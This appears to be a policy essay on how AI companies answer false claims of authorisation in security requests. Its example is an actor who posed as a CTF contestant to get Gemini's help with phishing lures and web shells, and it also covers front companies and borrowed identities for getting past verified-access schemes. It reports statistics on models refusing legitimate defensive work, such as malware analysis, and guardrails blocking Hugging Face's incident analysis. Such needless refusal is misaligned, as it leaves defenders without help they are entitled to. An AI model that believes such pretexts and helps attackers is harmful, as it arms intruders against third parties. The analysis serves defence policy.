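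According to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers. When it confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product, by email or both. After repeated violations, it may restrict the person's use of its AI products or their Google account. The person can appeal through a link in the notice.

This process works better on a careless customer, who could lose years of email along with a Google account, than on a spy using a disposable account. A warning would also tell the spy that Google is watching. GTIG does not say whether Google warned the CTF actor before disabling the accounts.

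To deal with a false claim any earlier, Google needs a rule that depends on more than the claim itself. It could limit some kinds of help for everyone, accept the claim but monitor the account, or check who the user is.

### Limiting certain help for everyone

Linder and colleagues propose judging requests by their technical content, which makes the stated purpose irrelevant. Under the strictest policy they sketch, a model helps only when a request carries low offensive risk and offers at least moderate benefit to defenders. In the CTF case, requests for phishing lures and web shells would almost certainly fail that test, and a request to explain a well-known flaw would probably pass. The actor's opening request is harder to classify because a plain search for flaws contributes little to an attack, but this one concerned a system that someone had already broken into.

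Such limits burden defenders and learners. Campbell and colleagues measured a similar burden with their prompts from the student competition. They searched the models' replies for typical refusal phrases and counted flat refusals, refusals with an explanation or deflection, and advice too generic to act on as withheld help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet withheld help 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

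The models often refused when the students most needed help. Leaving aside system hardening, they refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and none for reading logs.

The researchers counted "CTF" among the words that signal a claim of authorisation. When a prompt combined such a claim with a word like "exploit", the models refused half the time, compared with 28.7% when the prompt had such a word but no claim. The 50% rate is the highest in the study, but it is weak evidence about how models treat contest players because the group contained only about ten prompts, judging by the published percentages.

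Newer models may behave differently, but defenders still run into refusals. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Fortune, 2026), and ran it on their own machines.

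*The safety penalty*, an essay from Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, goes too far in arguing that refusals don't hinder attackers, since they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. The CTF actor returned to Gemini after a refusal and claimed to be playing in a contest, and UNC795 also kept using Gemini although it refused some requests. They would have had little reason to keep using Gemini if an unrestricted model had served them equally well.

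A better reply to the evidence from the student competition is that it mostly counts against crude limits. A policy that gave weight to defensive benefit would approve a request to harden a server. The 2024 models seem to have reacted to how much a request resembled an attack. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from a prompt's overall meaning (a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but hardly at all from trigger words and authorisation claims alone (0.57).

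A model can also give part of an answer, such as explaining a flaw without writing the finished attack. A contest player may even learn more this way, but would do worse in a contest designed for people working with AI.

### Believing the claim and watching the account

This is roughly what happened in the CTF case, whether or not Google intended it. Gemini answered as if the contest were real, and Google closed the accounts later. If Google took this approach deliberately, it could also check whether a user's later requests fitted the contest they claimed to be in. A request for phishing help would be a reason to look closer.

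OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) describes a version of this. The company compares possible misuse with threat intelligence to find hostile users and hijacked accounts. If the risk rises, it can reduce a user's quota, make the user sign in again, move the account to a lower level of access or remove access. The milder steps are useful when the evidence is weak, since they slow down a suspected intruder without shutting out a real capture-the-flag player.

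Monitoring detects misuse only after the model has helped, as happened in the CTF case. The harm from this delay depends on how much the answer helps an intruder. An explanation of a published flaw adds little to what a search engine would find, so late detection does little harm. A working attack on a particular server could do all its harm the same day. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable way to handle doubtful claims behind low-risk requests, but a poor one for the most dangerous requests.

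The information a company gathers by watching a hacker, such as the address of TEMP.Zagros's server, helps future victims more than the organisation whose system the hacker is already in.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Under verified access, a provider gives fuller cybersecurity help to users whose identity or organisation it has checked. This avoids the identical-prompt problem because the provider can answer the same prompt differently depending on who sent it.

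OpenAI launched its scheme as a pilot on 5 February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company acknowledged that a request to find flaws in code could be meant to help repair it or attack it, and that its restrictions had hindered honest work. Individuals went through an automated identity check, and organisations could seek a limited partnership. Verified users were still forbidden to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

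Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported an expansion of OpenAI's cyber defense program on 14 April, with new levels that gave users more powerful help if they passed stricter checks. Users at the highest level could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported plans to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and listed security education among the approved uses.

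OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives examples of how answers differ by access level. When a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declines, but the same model with trusted access writes it. When the user then asks to try the attack on a live server, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tests it on a local practice system.

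The second request contains no evidence that the server's owner agreed. OpenAI's check of the customer makes permission more likely, but it did not cover the target. OpenAI wrote in the same post that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people target and whether they have authorisation.

The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that the current two levels began on 10 August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking fixes, while Daybreak Red also covers authorised penetration testing and writing exploits.

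According to OpenAI, individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. Only organisations can apply for Red. Blue users get the standard refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. At both levels, customers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not share their access.

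Under a scheme like this, the CTF actor's story alone would not have been enough to get access, but a real player might not have done much better. Contest players write exploits, and OpenAI puts that work in Red, which is closed to individual applicants. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reported a test in which the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of the security requests, the Blue version about 2%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. If those requests were mostly offensive, Blue worked as OpenAI intended and would be little use to someone practising attacks at home.

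### Similar schemes at Google and Anthropic

Google had no comparable scheme to offer in its account of the CTF case, but on 2 September 2026 it launched the Fairwind Program (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The programme gives governments, operators of essential services and large technology platforms early access to Google's most advanced security models, and had more than 650 partners at launch. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page, Google runs background checks on applicants, and partners must track which employees use the models. Google admits only organisations, so the programme does not help an individual Gemini user who claims to be in a contest.

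Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is closer to OpenAI's scheme and has had three levels since October. Individuals, including bug bounty hunters, can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis and confirming that a flaw is real. Penetration testing and exploit development need Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. The highest level covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

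| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Trusted Access (Daybreak) | Cyber Verification Program | Fairwind |
| Can individuals apply? | Yes, for defensive work | Yes, for defensive work | No |
| Main checks | Identity check and physical key for individuals, review of organisations | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie, plus business details for organisations | Background checks on organisations |
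| Examples of what stays prohibited | Testing without permission, sharing access | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, any request with stated malicious intent | Use outside defence and research, sharing access |

### Who is shut out and who could still get in

Verified access works badly for hobbyists. A 16-year-old who plays in contests cannot join OpenAI's scheme at all, and an adult who plays alone cannot apply for the OpenAI or Anthropic access levels that cover writing exploits. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Verification can also go wrong for people who qualify. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after a technical fault in its checks, then apologised and told them to apply again.

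People outside these schemes can still use the ordinary models. Anthropic notes that anyone can use those to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. But if a company makes the standard version stricter because verified users have an alternative, hobbyists lose help they used to have.

Verification also reduces users' privacy. Applicants hand over identity documents, and Anthropic keeps records of members' requests by default to look for misuse. Security work often involves passwords, customers' data and unrepaired flaws. Hugging Face said one benefit of running its own model was that none of this material left its systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control, which would ease the problem for companies but not for independent researchers.

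A determined hacker might also get in with a borrowed or false identity. OpenAI's physical key makes this harder because a password alone is not enough to sign in. Fake companies are a more serious problem for a scheme that trusts organisations. The GTG-1002 operators only told Claude that they worked for security firms, but a government could register a real firm and employ real testers. Anthropic asks testing firms for evidence for its Red Team level, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw, and a front company could earn both given time.

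An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page shows that the company also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel a member to give up access. That may keep out front companies, but also honest firms whose governments could force them to hand over access.

Verification still makes deception harder. The CTF actor only had to claim to be playing in a contest, whereas a hacker whose approved company loses access has to set up another one.

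Even if a user's identity is genuine, the system they are targeting may not be a contest server. Contest organisers could register their players and practice systems with an AI company for the days of the event. The company could then check a user's claim directly, and a student without a business or an accreditation would have a way to prove it.
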